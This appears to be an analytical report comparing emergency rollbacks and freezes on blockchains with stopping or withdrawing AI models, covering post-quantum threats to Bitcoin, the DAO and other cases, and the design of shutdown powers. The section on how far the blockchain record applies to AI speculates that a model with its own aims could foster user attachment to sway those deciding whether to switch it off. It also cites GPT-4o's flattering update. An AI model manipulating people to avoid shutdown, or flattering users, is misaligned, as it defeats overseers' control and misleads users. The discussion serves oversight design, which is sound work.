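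The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed the next day that the secret discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's lattice papers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He saw "no immediate threat" and did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery. The NCSC called for urgent action but kept its timetable. Amazon, Apple, Google and five other technology companies backed the US call to switch sooner (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

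It is unclear whether the discoveries affect blockchains. The NSA told operators to remove several methods, including some that cryptocurrencies use, but did not say anyone had broken them. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the choice of methods that someone may have found an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that runs on ordinary computers. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that one such curve, P-256, was broken. Bitcoin and Ethereum accounts use a different 256-bit curve, so an attack on P-256 might not work against them.

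Cryptographers also call a method broken if an attack needs fewer steps than it should, even when nobody could carry the attack out. At a billion billion steps a second, an attack that needs 2¹⁰⁰ steps would take about 40,000 years, while one that needs 2⁸⁰ would take two weeks. Blockchain users need to know which kind of attack they face, but the people who know are not telling them. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA has already stopped the companies' AI research on cryptography and wants a "first look" at any later findings.

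### Bitcoin's promise and Ethereum's target

On 3 December nine Bitcoin developers made post-quantum signatures their top priority. One was Pieter Wuille, who had helped to repair the 2013 split. In their *Joint statement on post-quantum signature prioritization* (Poinsot, Fields and colleagues, 2026), they wrote that they knew of no concrete attack and had no private information. By the end of January 2027 they intend to draft proposals for a new signature method, a way to use it in Bitcoin's payment rules, and at least one new type of output (the ledger entry that holds coins). They signed as individuals and left adoption to Bitcoin's users.

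Those drafts will protect coins only after developers agree on one design and release it, miners enforce it, and wallet makers and exchanges support it. Each owner must then move their coins into the new type of output. In 2010 and 2013, users who did nothing ended up on the repaired chain with their coins safe. If this change is a soft fork, they can again stay on the main chain without acting, but their coins will be as exposed as before.

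Moving the coins could take months. Suppose, for illustration, that owners have to move 50 million holdings, each in its own transaction. At seven transactions a second, that would take 83 days if nobody used Bitcoin for anything else.

Post-quantum signatures are also much larger. In the smallest version of ML-DSA, NIST's lattice-based signature standard, a signature is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for Bitcoin's newer method. Choosing a large signature could revive the argument over block size that divided Bitcoin from 2015 to 2017.

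SegWit, the upgrade at the centre of that dispute, took about 20 months from its first draft to activation. At the same pace, proposals drafted in January 2027 would take effect in about September 2028. The comparison is rough because Bitcoin's users now have a stronger reason to agree. A group of nine institutions, including BlackRock, Coinbase and Fidelity, has also promised to fund, review and test the proposals, according to CoinLab's *BlackRock, Coinbase, Fidelity back Bitcoin post-quantum plan* (2026). But Soghoian warns that rushed upgrades can take important systems down. A mistake in Bitcoin's new signature code could also let thieves steal coins without any advance in mathematics.

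Ethereum had set a date before the agencies' warning. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Flags AI Risk to Bitcoin, Ethereum Security* (2026) reported on 1 December that the Ethereum Foundation was aiming for mid-2028 and might move faster. Justin Drake, a researcher there, forecast that as early as 2027 or 2028, AI could help people find an attack on elliptic curves that runs on ordinary computers. A Foundation team is using undisclosed AI models to look for such attacks. Drake's dates depend on future mathematics, so they could easily be too early or too late.

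Ethereum's validators also sign their votes on which blocks are final. An attacker who could forge enough of those signatures could finalise a false history without owning any of the pledged coins. The attacker could also sign contradictory votes in honest validators' names, and Ethereum's software would then destroy some of the coins those validators had pledged. *Bitcoin faces its biggest crisis yet* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Buterin has warned that the cryptography behind the validators is "no longer comfortably safe" and is working with others on an upgrade.

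Ethereum normally makes such changes through a hard fork, which validators and exchanges would have to adopt. Account holders would then have to switch to the new signatures, as on Bitcoin.

| Who | Target date | What they plan to have done | Whose action it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin developers | End of January 2027 | Drafted proposals | The nine signatories |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027 | Moved their own systems to post-quantum cryptography | Each company |
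| Ethereum Foundation | Mid-2028 | Upgraded Ethereum's cryptography | Developers, validators, exchanges, wallet makers and account holders |
| US government | 2031 | Moved its most important systems to post-quantum signatures | Agencies, under a presidential order |

Anthropic and OpenAI could move their deadlines up by several years because they did not need millions of strangers to agree. Holders who doubt that their chain will be ready can sell their coins and buy others. Roberts writes that the price of Zcash, a cryptocurrency for private payments, rose sharply that week on reports of its head start on a quantum upgrade.

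### Freeze the old coins, or leave them to whoever breaks the keys

Bitcoin's ledger usually shows only a fingerprint of a public key until the owner first spends from that address. Many early coins are more exposed because the ledger contains the public key itself, so an attacker can start trying to derive the private key at any time. Roberts counts about 6 million exposed coins belonging to Satoshi Nakamoto and other early owners. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Developers Target End of January 2027 for Quantum-Resistant Proposals* (2026) estimates Nakamoto's alone at 1.1 million. At Roberts's price of about $48,000 per coin, the 6 million coins are worth $288 billion and Nakamoto's $53 billion.

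Owners who still have their private keys can move their coins once an upgrade is ready. Nobody can do this for coins whose owners have died or lost their keys, and those coins look the same as the savings of someone who is waiting. Some leading Bitcoin figures therefore want a deadline, after which the network would block transfers of coins that haven't been moved. Others would leave the rules alone, even if thieves then take the coins.

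Supporters of a freeze argue that it takes little from the owners, because they would lose the coins to a thief anyway. It would also protect everyone else from a thief who sold millions of coins at once. But this argument assumes that an attack will come. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the owners of 600,000 of the 6 million coins would return after the deadline, and that a thief has a 50% chance of taking all 6 million first. Without a freeze, on average, thieves would get 3 million coins and the returning owners would keep 300,000. With a freeze, neither thieves nor owners would get any.

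Opponents see a freeze as confiscation, which Roberts says they expect from a bank or a government. Bitcoin's owners bought or mined their coins under a rule that whoever has the key can spend them, with no deadline. If the community can cancel this right for a good reason, officials may ask it to do so for other reasons. Michael Saylor, whose company Strategy owns a large amount of bitcoin, rejects a freeze, according to *Nine Bitcoin Developers Target January 2027 Deadline For Quantum-Resistant Signatures* (Prior, 2026).

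The precedents do not settle the dispute. Ethereum's 2016 fork took coins from a thief, and Bitcoin's 2010 repair erased coins that had never been valid. A freeze of old bitcoins would stop owners who had done nothing wrong from spending their coins. Steem's producers also froze coins before the owner had misused them, but they believed this particular buyer was about to break the founders' promises. Many people who would lose from a Bitcoin freeze are absent and can't argue their case, while everyone deciding would gain if the supply of coins stayed small.

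A freeze would also be easier to impose than to lift. Miners with most of the computing power could enforce it as a soft fork, but letting the coins move again would take a hard fork, unless the original change included an end date or another way for owners to prove their claim. This is a strong reason to give years of notice and design the recovery process before any freeze, though an early attack could leave no time for either.

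A milder rule could limit how quickly the old coins move. Most of Nakamoto's 1.1 million coins are in separate holdings of 50, or about 22,000 holdings in all. If each block could include a transfer from only one holding, a thief would need about five months to take them all. That would reduce the effect on the price, but the thief would still get the coins.

Roberts expects the argument to continue for a long time, and sees a real possibility that hackers will drain the old wallets before it ends. He would like an emergency council of developers, exchanges, miners and banks to push an upgrade through, but accepts that Bitcoin's users do not recognise leaders. If the users cannot agree, the existing rules stay in force and whoever breaks the keys first gets the coins.

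### The false claim of 4 December

Few facts were available, so people began to guess. On the evening of 2 December, Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, called the secret findings a "big deal". In a post he later deleted, he suggested they were worse than a break of RSA-2048, a widely used encryption method. Bitcoin holders sold coins at a combined loss of about $4 billion on 3 December, according to CryptoDesk's *Bitcoin Developers Set a January Deadline After the $4 Billion Capitulation* (2026).

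The next day a rumour spread that OpenAI had proved P = BQP, which the company denied. Such a proof would mean that ordinary computers can efficiently solve every problem that quantum computers can, including the one that protects Bitcoin's keys. Even a real proof might not have given thieves a usable attack, since a method can be efficient in the mathematical sense and still be too slow in practice.

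Bitcoin fell below $42,000 that day, its lowest price since early 2024, the Chinese financial site CFi.CN reported. EconoTimes had reported a price of about $59,500 early on 1 December. The rumour can't explain most of that fall, because the price was already dropping. Its effect is clearer in the shares of three companies that build quantum computers. They had risen by about 40% that week on fears that quantum machines would break Bitcoin, then fell by more than 10% on the rumour that Bitcoin could be broken without one.

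A falling price affects the people who would have to carry out a repair. Miners earn bitcoins but pay for electricity in ordinary money, so some may switch off their machines, which makes the network cheaper to attack. Sabin (2026) points out in *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again* that a false alarm also makes the next warning harder to believe. In October, early warnings about flaws in PHP, a language that many websites use, had also proved exaggerated. Supporters of an emergency freeze would have to persuade miners and exchanges that an attack was close, and those people would remember the rumour about OpenAI.

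Soghoian wants the government to brief independent cryptographers, let them speak publicly, and communicate mainly through NIST rather than the NSA. The cryptographers might be able to tell blockchain users whether their curve is affected without publishing the method. Even a yes or no would hint to attackers where to look, but it would also give users a better basis for setting a deadline than social media posts.

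## Speed, winners and legitimacy across the cases

Bitcoin's developers are trying to agree on a repair before anyone needs it, but in most of the cases below, people decided after the harm had begun. The time to stop runs from the start of the harm until it ended or somebody took the first effective step against it. The time to settle runs from the same point until people had a lasting remedy. For Claude Fable 5, both run from the government's order.

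| Case | Time to stop | Time to settle | Who had to agree | Who prevailed | Main legitimacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin's extra coins, 2010 | 6 hours, to a patch | 15 hours | Miners with most of the computing power | Nearly everyone | Almost none |
| Bitcoin's accidental split, 2013 | Under 2 hours, to a decision | 6 to 8 hours | A few developers and 2 pool operators | The developers | Worry about how few people decided |
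| Bitcoin's block size, 2015–2017 | – | Over 2 years | Miners, developers, exchanges and users | Opponents of larger blocks | A lasting split |
| The DAO, 2016 | 6 hours, for unknown reasons | 33 days | Developers, most miners and exchanges | The fund's investors | A lasting split |
| Parity's wallets, 2017–2018 | – | Never | Developers, most miners and exchanges | Opponents of a rescue | Owners still locked out |
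| Steem, 2020 | Never | 18 days, by leaving | 17 of 20 producers | Sun on Steem, his opponents on Hive | Seized coins and a lawsuit |
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | – | 4 days | 4 directors, facing 747 staff | Altman, staff and investors | Doubt that the board can restrain its chief executive |
| GPT-4o's flattering update, 2025 | 3 days | 5 days | 1 company | OpenAI, with little opposition | No outside check on the repair |
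| Cetus on Sui, 2025 | Half an hour, to close its pools | 7 days to a vote, 17 to reopening | Validators with a third of the coins, then a wider vote | Cetus's users | Fear that validators can freeze anyone |
| Fable 5, 2026 | Under 5 hours | 18 days | 1 government department and 1 company | The government, then Anthropic on conditions | Allies' trust |
| The Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | 58 hours | 18 days, to lock away the last model | 2 companies | Both companies | A lawsuit by California |
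| Cronos, 2026 | 103 minutes | 11 hours | Most of 33 validators | Tectonic's depositors | Unrelated trades erased |
| Harmony, 2026 | 7 hours, to pause its bridge | 6 days | Validators and exchanges | Harmony's team | Several days of payments erased |

### How the need for agreement slows a repair

Small groups usually acted faster than large ones. Cronos has only 33 validators, all invited, according to Layerqu, a site that tracks blockchains' exposure to quantum computers. The Cronos chain was working again 11 hours after the attack began, The Block reported. Ethereum took more than a month to reverse the theft from The DAO.

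Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, tested this pattern on 52 well-documented interventions. A few people with special keys typically contained an incident in about 30 minutes, while a council took 60 to 90 minutes and a vote took days or weeks. The comparison overstates the harm done by slow votes, because a vote often comes after somebody has stopped the damage. Sui's validators froze most of the money stolen from Cetus a week before their vote ended, so the slow vote gave the thief no extra time to use it.

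Adding parties slows a decision most when all of them have to agree. Suppose each party has a 90% chance of agreeing within an hour, independently of the others. The chance that everyone agrees in time is 73% with three parties, 35% with ten and 3% with 33. If only 22 of the 33 have to agree, the chance is above 99.9%. A blockchain with many operators can therefore still act quickly, as long as it doesn't need all of them to agree. Recalling copied model weights requires agreement from everyone who has a copy, since one refusal keeps the model in use.

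Disagreement affects speed more than the number of people involved does, because people who share an interest don't decide independently. At OpenAI, 747 employees signed the letter within about a day. The US government and Anthropic were only two parties, but they took 18 days to settle the terms for Fable's return.

Some delays come from slow detection rather than slow agreement. Stellar Development Foundation's *State archival issue post-mortem* describes a bug that began corrupting data on the Stellar blockchain on 4 September 2025 and went unnoticed for 35 days. The foundation and the validators then contained it within about a day and finished the repair two weeks after finding it, so about 70% of the episode had passed before anyone had a decision to make. The developers of the Concordium blockchain were luckier. According to Concordium's *Testnet Incident Report*, a researcher privately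 reported a flaw on 29 April, and by the early hours of 1 May validators with over a third of the pledged coins were running repaired software, which was enough to make an attack on the main network impossible.

### Who got their way

The winners usually controlled something that others could not quickly replace. At OpenAI this was skilled staff, and on Steem it was the coins that exchanges held for their customers. In the DAO dispute, Ethereum's developers wrote the software that most miners ran and decided how to choose its default setting.

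People with this kind of control may also have less reason to compromise. *The Political Economy of Blockchain Governance* (Lee, Moroz and Parkes, 2020) uses a formal model to show that network effects, the extra value a system has when more people use it, can motivate less moderate proposals. The ten-operator example suggests that this happens because a developer can ignore objections below a certain strength. The four dissenters there will follow a change they dislike as long as being on their preferred chain is worth less than 3 to them.

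This explanation is too easy to apply in hindsight, because one can nearly always find something scarce that the winner controlled. SegWit2x, the failed plan for larger Bitcoin blocks, is a better test, because anyone who expected computing power to decide the outcome would have been wrong. Control over which coin the exchanges would call "bitcoin" would have been a better guess. Parity is another exception, since it chose not to use its popular software to force a rescue.

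Winning did not reliably make anyone safer. The winners on Sui and Cronos recovered money for people who had lost it. On Steem, the exchanges used their customers' coins to help Sun take over the network, against the wishes of some of those customers. OpenAI's staff kept the company together by forcing out directors whose job was to keep it in check.

### The price of acting and of refusing

When a few operators stop a system, its users learn that the operators can do it again. Elem and Talmon cite a survey of 166 blockchains, which found that 16 had working functions for freezing money and 19 more could add one fairly easily. Users also care where such a power comes from. After the exchange Bybit listed VeChain among blockchains with hidden freezing powers, VeChain replied that its community had approved its blocklist in a 2019 vote.

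Refusing to intervene leaves the loss with the victims. Parity's users still cannot reach their ether, though an intervention might have recovered all of it. Ethereum did not reverse the 2025 Bybit theft either, and the exchange's customers were protected only because it could replace the money itself.

Elem and Talmon tried to measure community reactions by using a program to score the tone of the words in 271 online posts from −1 to +1. The average was +0.03, almost neutral. Posts about a recovery at StakeWise, a service for pledging ether, averaged +0.21, while posts about the lending application Aave averaged −0.20. These scores are weak evidence about trust because they don't distinguish approval of a freeze from relief at a refund, and people who have left a network may not post about it.

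A narrower remedy seems to damage trust less. When Flow replaced its planned rollback with a targeted repair, CoinDesk quoted the analyst Matthew Jessup, who thought the repair had no implications for decentralisation, although it gave one account power over other people's coins. Narrow action need not be less effective either. In Elem and Talmon's sample, the median success in containing losses was 26% for actions against particular accounts or functions and 10% for actions that affected a whole application or network.

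Famous cases also make reversals look easier than they are. A companion post to the study *Legitimate Overrides* reports that people tried to intervene for 80.6% of the money at risk but recovered only 26.5%. The study reports an average success of 87.8% for votes, but that figure comes from five cases, including The DAO and Cetus, and people seldom have time to vote unless the money is already stuck or frozen. The AI cases have a similar bias. They became public through users' complaints, a staff revolt, a government order and a break-in at another company, so they are little help in understanding withdrawals that no outsider noticed.

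### What share people could still recover

For three of the thefts, in millions, the recoverable share, meaning the part of the loss that people could still undo, was:

- The DAO: (3.6 − 0) ÷ 3.6 = 1, in ether
- Cetus: (223 − 60) ÷ 223 = 0.73, in dollars, using the figures from Digital Money Box
- Cronos: (120.4 − 9.19) ÷ 120.4 = 0.92, in dollars

The Block's *Crypto.com-linked Cronos network halts after Tectonic exploit estimated at $75 million* (2026) reported the first estimates of the two Cronos amounts. These also give 0.92, partly by luck, because both estimates were too low.

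Delay affected the thefts differently. If money left Cronos at a steady rate, a halt when the team noticed the attack would have limited the loss to about $3.2 million and raised the share to 0.97. The DAO's share would have stayed at 1 for about 41 days, then could have fallen to zero almost at once.

If an AI model exists only on its developer's servers, the developer can prevent all future use by switching it off, but cannot undo everything the model has already done. Suppose an agent makes 50 changes an hour to customers' systems. Backups can undo 45 of them, but the other five are payments and messages, which nobody can undo. If the developer stops the agent after two hours, 90 of its 100 changes are recoverable, a share of 0.9. After 20 hours the share is still 0.9, but the number of permanent changes has grown from 10 to 100, which a company tracking only the share would miss.

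If someone has copied the weights, the developer has lost exclusive control of the model. Even one outside copy makes that loss entirely unrecoverable, so the recoverable share is (1 − 1) ÷ 1 = 0. A copied model is as hard to eliminate as a blockchain network, which people can rebuild from one surviving copy (De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers, 2024, *Blockchain Technology and the Rule of Code*).

Cloud companies would hinder some attacks more than others by refusing to run the stolen model. If companies with 95% of the suitable machines refused, an attack that would have used every suitable machine would have at most a twentieth of the computing power. An attack that needs only one short run on one machine would still have enough.

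### How far the blockchain record applies to AI

A company can stop its own model much faster than a community can change a blockchain. De Filippi and colleagues contrast online platforms, whose users can only accept the operator's changes or leave, with blockchains, whose rules change only if users agree to run new software. A model on a company's servers is a platform in this sense, so switching it off would probably take less time than the long disputes over Bitcoin and Ethereum did.

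But blockchains make the repair look easier than it would be after an AI failure. Their shared record let an outside analyst find Harmony's forged coins and let validators choose an exact block to return to. An AI agent's effects may be spread across software, bank accounts, private messages and people's decisions. No shared ledger covers all of these, and often only the developer has the agent's logs.

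A long shutdown could also do more harm in AI than on a blockchain. A blockchain halt mostly delays payments and trades, but if a hospital relied on a model to schedule operations, each extra day without it could harm patients. A company that stopped all its models might lose the tools it needed to find out what had gone wrong.

AI could also influence the people who decide whether to stop it. Thieves can argue publicly for themselves, as someone claiming to be The DAO's thief did in an open letter, but a model may already talk to millions of users, summarise the evidence for managers and draft their incident reports. GPT-4o's users fought for its return because they liked it and relied on it. A model with its own aims could learn to encourage such attachment and reliance. No case in the table was decided by a model deliberately persuading the people who could switch it off, so the cases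 cannot show how well people would resist. Managers would be safer judging a suspect model on evidence it had not selected or summarised.

### Buterin's case against relying on the community

In 2023 Vitalik Buterin wrote an essay arguing that applications should not rely on Ethereum's community to rescue them. He was responding partly to EigenLayer, a planned system for "restaking", in which validators pledge the same coins to protect other applications as well as Ethereum. According to Blockworks' *Don't Overuse Social Consensus, Vitalik Warns*, he accepted that validators could safely reuse their coins if the applications dealt with their own failures, but objected to applications that expected Ethereum's users to fork the chain when something went wrong.

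Buterin imagined a developer called Hermione, whose payment network becomes the largest built on Ethereum. She advertises it as the safest because a theft would be so large that the community would have "no choice but to fork". Her customers would have less reason to check her code, and she would have a reason to grow until nobody could let her fail. Each rescue would also force Ethereum's users to judge a dispute that their software cannot decide. Buterin thinks a blockchain benefits greatly from agreeing only on what computers can check mathematically. EigenLayer's co-founder, Sreeram Kannan, quickly agreed that applications should not rely on Ethereum to fork for their mistakes.

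Tectonic's position on Cronos was similar to Hermione's. It held nearly half the chain's capital, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Cronos Blockchain Halts After Tectonic Exploit Leaves Most Funds Stranded On-Chain* (2026), and validators rolled back everyone's transactions after it failed.

A promise to refuse rollbacks is easiest to keep when the loss is small. Blockworks treats the Parity decision as a precedent that Ethereum's transactions are final, but no loss of as large a share of all ether as The DAO's has tested it yet.

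Buterin's warning about incentives also applies to AI companies. A developer that expects officials, staff and rival companies to help in a crisis has less reason to pay for safeguards, and several developers may be counting on the same few experts. His remedy, that Ethereum's community refuse to rescue people who chose a risky application, would work less well for AI. The victims of an AI failure may never have used the model, and refusing to help them would do little to make its developer more careful.

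### Exit, voice and the cost of leaving

Albert Hirschman wrote *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) partly to convince other economists that complaints, like the loss of customers, can improve an organisation. He also argued that each can weaken the other. In *Now the Code Runs Itself* (2018), Reijers, Wuisman and colleagues use this argument to explain a weakness of forks. If people can leave easily, they have less need to voice their dissatisfaction and solve problems together. They call for ways to discourage communities from relying too much on exit and to give members better ways to express disagreement.

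A threat to leave can also strengthen voice. A week after SegWit2x was cancelled, CoinDesk published a commentary arguing that the possibility of forking had changed how Bitcoin's users debated one another. The OpenAI letter worked similarly, since the staff got what they wanted without leaving.

*Cryptocurrency Forking as Voice and Exit* predicted that Bitcoin Cash and similar breakaway coins would probably die off, because people tend to use the network that others use. Bitcoin Cash has survived, but leaving has become harder on mature blockchains. *Disruptive Secession Displaced* attributes this difficulty partly to the businesses built around those blockchains and to dollar-backed coins. A company that holds one dollar for each of its coins cannot honour two copies of every coin after a split, so the dissenters' copies would be worthless unless the company chose their side. Ethereum Classic's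 founders barely faced this problem in 2016.

Customers and attackers can weaken a stop in AI by moving to rival models, as they could when Fable 5 went offline. Researchers who oppose a pause can also take their skills to a company that has not paused. Reducing the total danger may therefore require several competitors to stop together, which brings back the delays of getting many parties to agree.

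### Who may declare an emergency

Reijers and colleagues compare the DAO dispute to an older argument between the legal theorists Hans Kelsen and Carl Schmitt. Kelsen thought that a legal order could rest on rules, with no individual imposing their will on the others. Schmitt, who later supported the Nazis, replied that rules work only in normal conditions and that the real ruler is whoever decides when conditions are no longer normal. Reijers and colleagues use Schmitt's objection as a challenge to blockchains but do not endorse it.

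Ethereum had no rule in 2016 about who could declare an emergency, what powers that person would have or when those powers would end. Reijers and colleagues conclude that users who installed the fork's software were approving a decision others had made for them, rather than exercising power of their own. This is a good account of who set the agenda, but it understates the power of miners, some of whom refused to adopt the fork.

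The paper suggests that blockchain communities could learn from Clinton Rossiter's 1948 study of "constitutional dictatorship", in which democracies use emergency powers in a way that preserves normal government. Rossiter also observed that the people who hold such powers usually also decide whether an emergency exists. When the Commerce Department ordered the withdrawal of Fable 5, it both decided that there was an emergency and used the power to respond to it.

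*Blockchain technology and polycentric governance* (De Filippi, Mannan and colleagues, 2024; excerpted by the P2P Foundation) sets out conditions for legitimacy. Insiders need a part in decisions that directly affect them and a way to leave, while outsiders need assurance that the system will not purposefully harm them. Cronos Network called its halt a "validator-consensus emergency action", but the traders whose purchases it cancelled had no part in that consensus. With AI, the condition for outsiders matters more and is probably too weak. Nobody at OpenAI set out to harm Hugging Face, but Hugging Face had no say in whether OpenAI's test should continue.

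### Preparing a stop in advance

A company or community can save time by naming the people who may order a stop, but those people then hold the power on ordinary days too. Elem and Talmon express this trade-off as a formula:

expected cost = standing cost of the power + the sum, over possible incidents, of probability × (time to contain × damage per hour + disruption)

Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of an incident that does $1 million of damage an hour, and that stopping it causes $5 million of disruption. Suppose also that having a council that can act in one hour reduces trust, at a cost of $4 million a year. The council's expected annual cost is 4 + 0.1 × (1 + 5) = $4.6 million. A vote that takes 72 hours doesn't have the annual cost in trust, but its expected annual cost is 0.1 × (72 + 5) = $7.7 million. The vote is cheaper if the annual chance of an incident is below about 5.6%.

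Elem and Talmon accept that designers cannot estimate the standing cost with much confidence. The formula also counts disruption only once, however long the stop lasts, which would be wrong for a model that hospitals need every day. Damage may not grow steadily either. If someone steals the weights, most of the damage could be done in the minute when the copy leaves.

StakeWise limited its staff's power by giving emergency control to a group of seven, with only one seat for its core team. The group recovered $20.7 million in November 2025. In Elem and Talmon's sample, councils like this contained 54% of losses on average, compared with 38% for holders of special keys. But the study had only nine council cases, and the councils may have faced easier incidents.

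Agreed triggers would tell these people when to act. Elem and Talmon advised users of the blockchain Gnosis to set thresholds for factors such as the share of money affected, combine them into a score and publish the criteria before any incident. This protects people who follow the rules from blame for a false alarm, and makes it harder for officials to invent a reason afterwards. But attackers can read the thresholds and stay below them. An AI company could publish the types of evidence that would justify a stop and show the exact limits only to outside auditors. It could also allow staff to act on dangers that the list does not cover.

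A named person and a clear trigger don't help much if the stop doesn't work. In November 2025, Sonic, another blockchain, froze a suspected thief's accounts within two hours. The freeze blocked direct transfers but not signed permissions that let a different account move the coins, and 78.5% of the money was lost. A rehearsal with someone playing the thief might have exposed the gap. AI companies could rehearse by switching some real work to an older model for an hour, then checking how long the last copy of the newer model kept running and what broke without it. OpenAI might have learned from such a rehearsal that it could not quickly find every version of the model behind the July break-in.

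Powers that expire limit abuse, but they can expire too soon. When an attacker exploited Balancer, a trading application, in November 2025, its team could pause some of the newer pools, but the power to pause certain older pools had expired, and the attack succeeded there. Temporary powers can also become permanent. Elem and Talmon cite Israel, which has repeatedly renewed a state of emergency since 1948. They recommend that councils be regularly reauthorised, and that a power to pause end only after the system has passed agreed security tests.

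The power to stop an AI model should last at least as long as the model is in use, because new dangers can appear after release. But each stop should have a short deadline. For example, the named person could order a stop for 48 hours, and a separate group that had seen the evidence would have to approve any extension.
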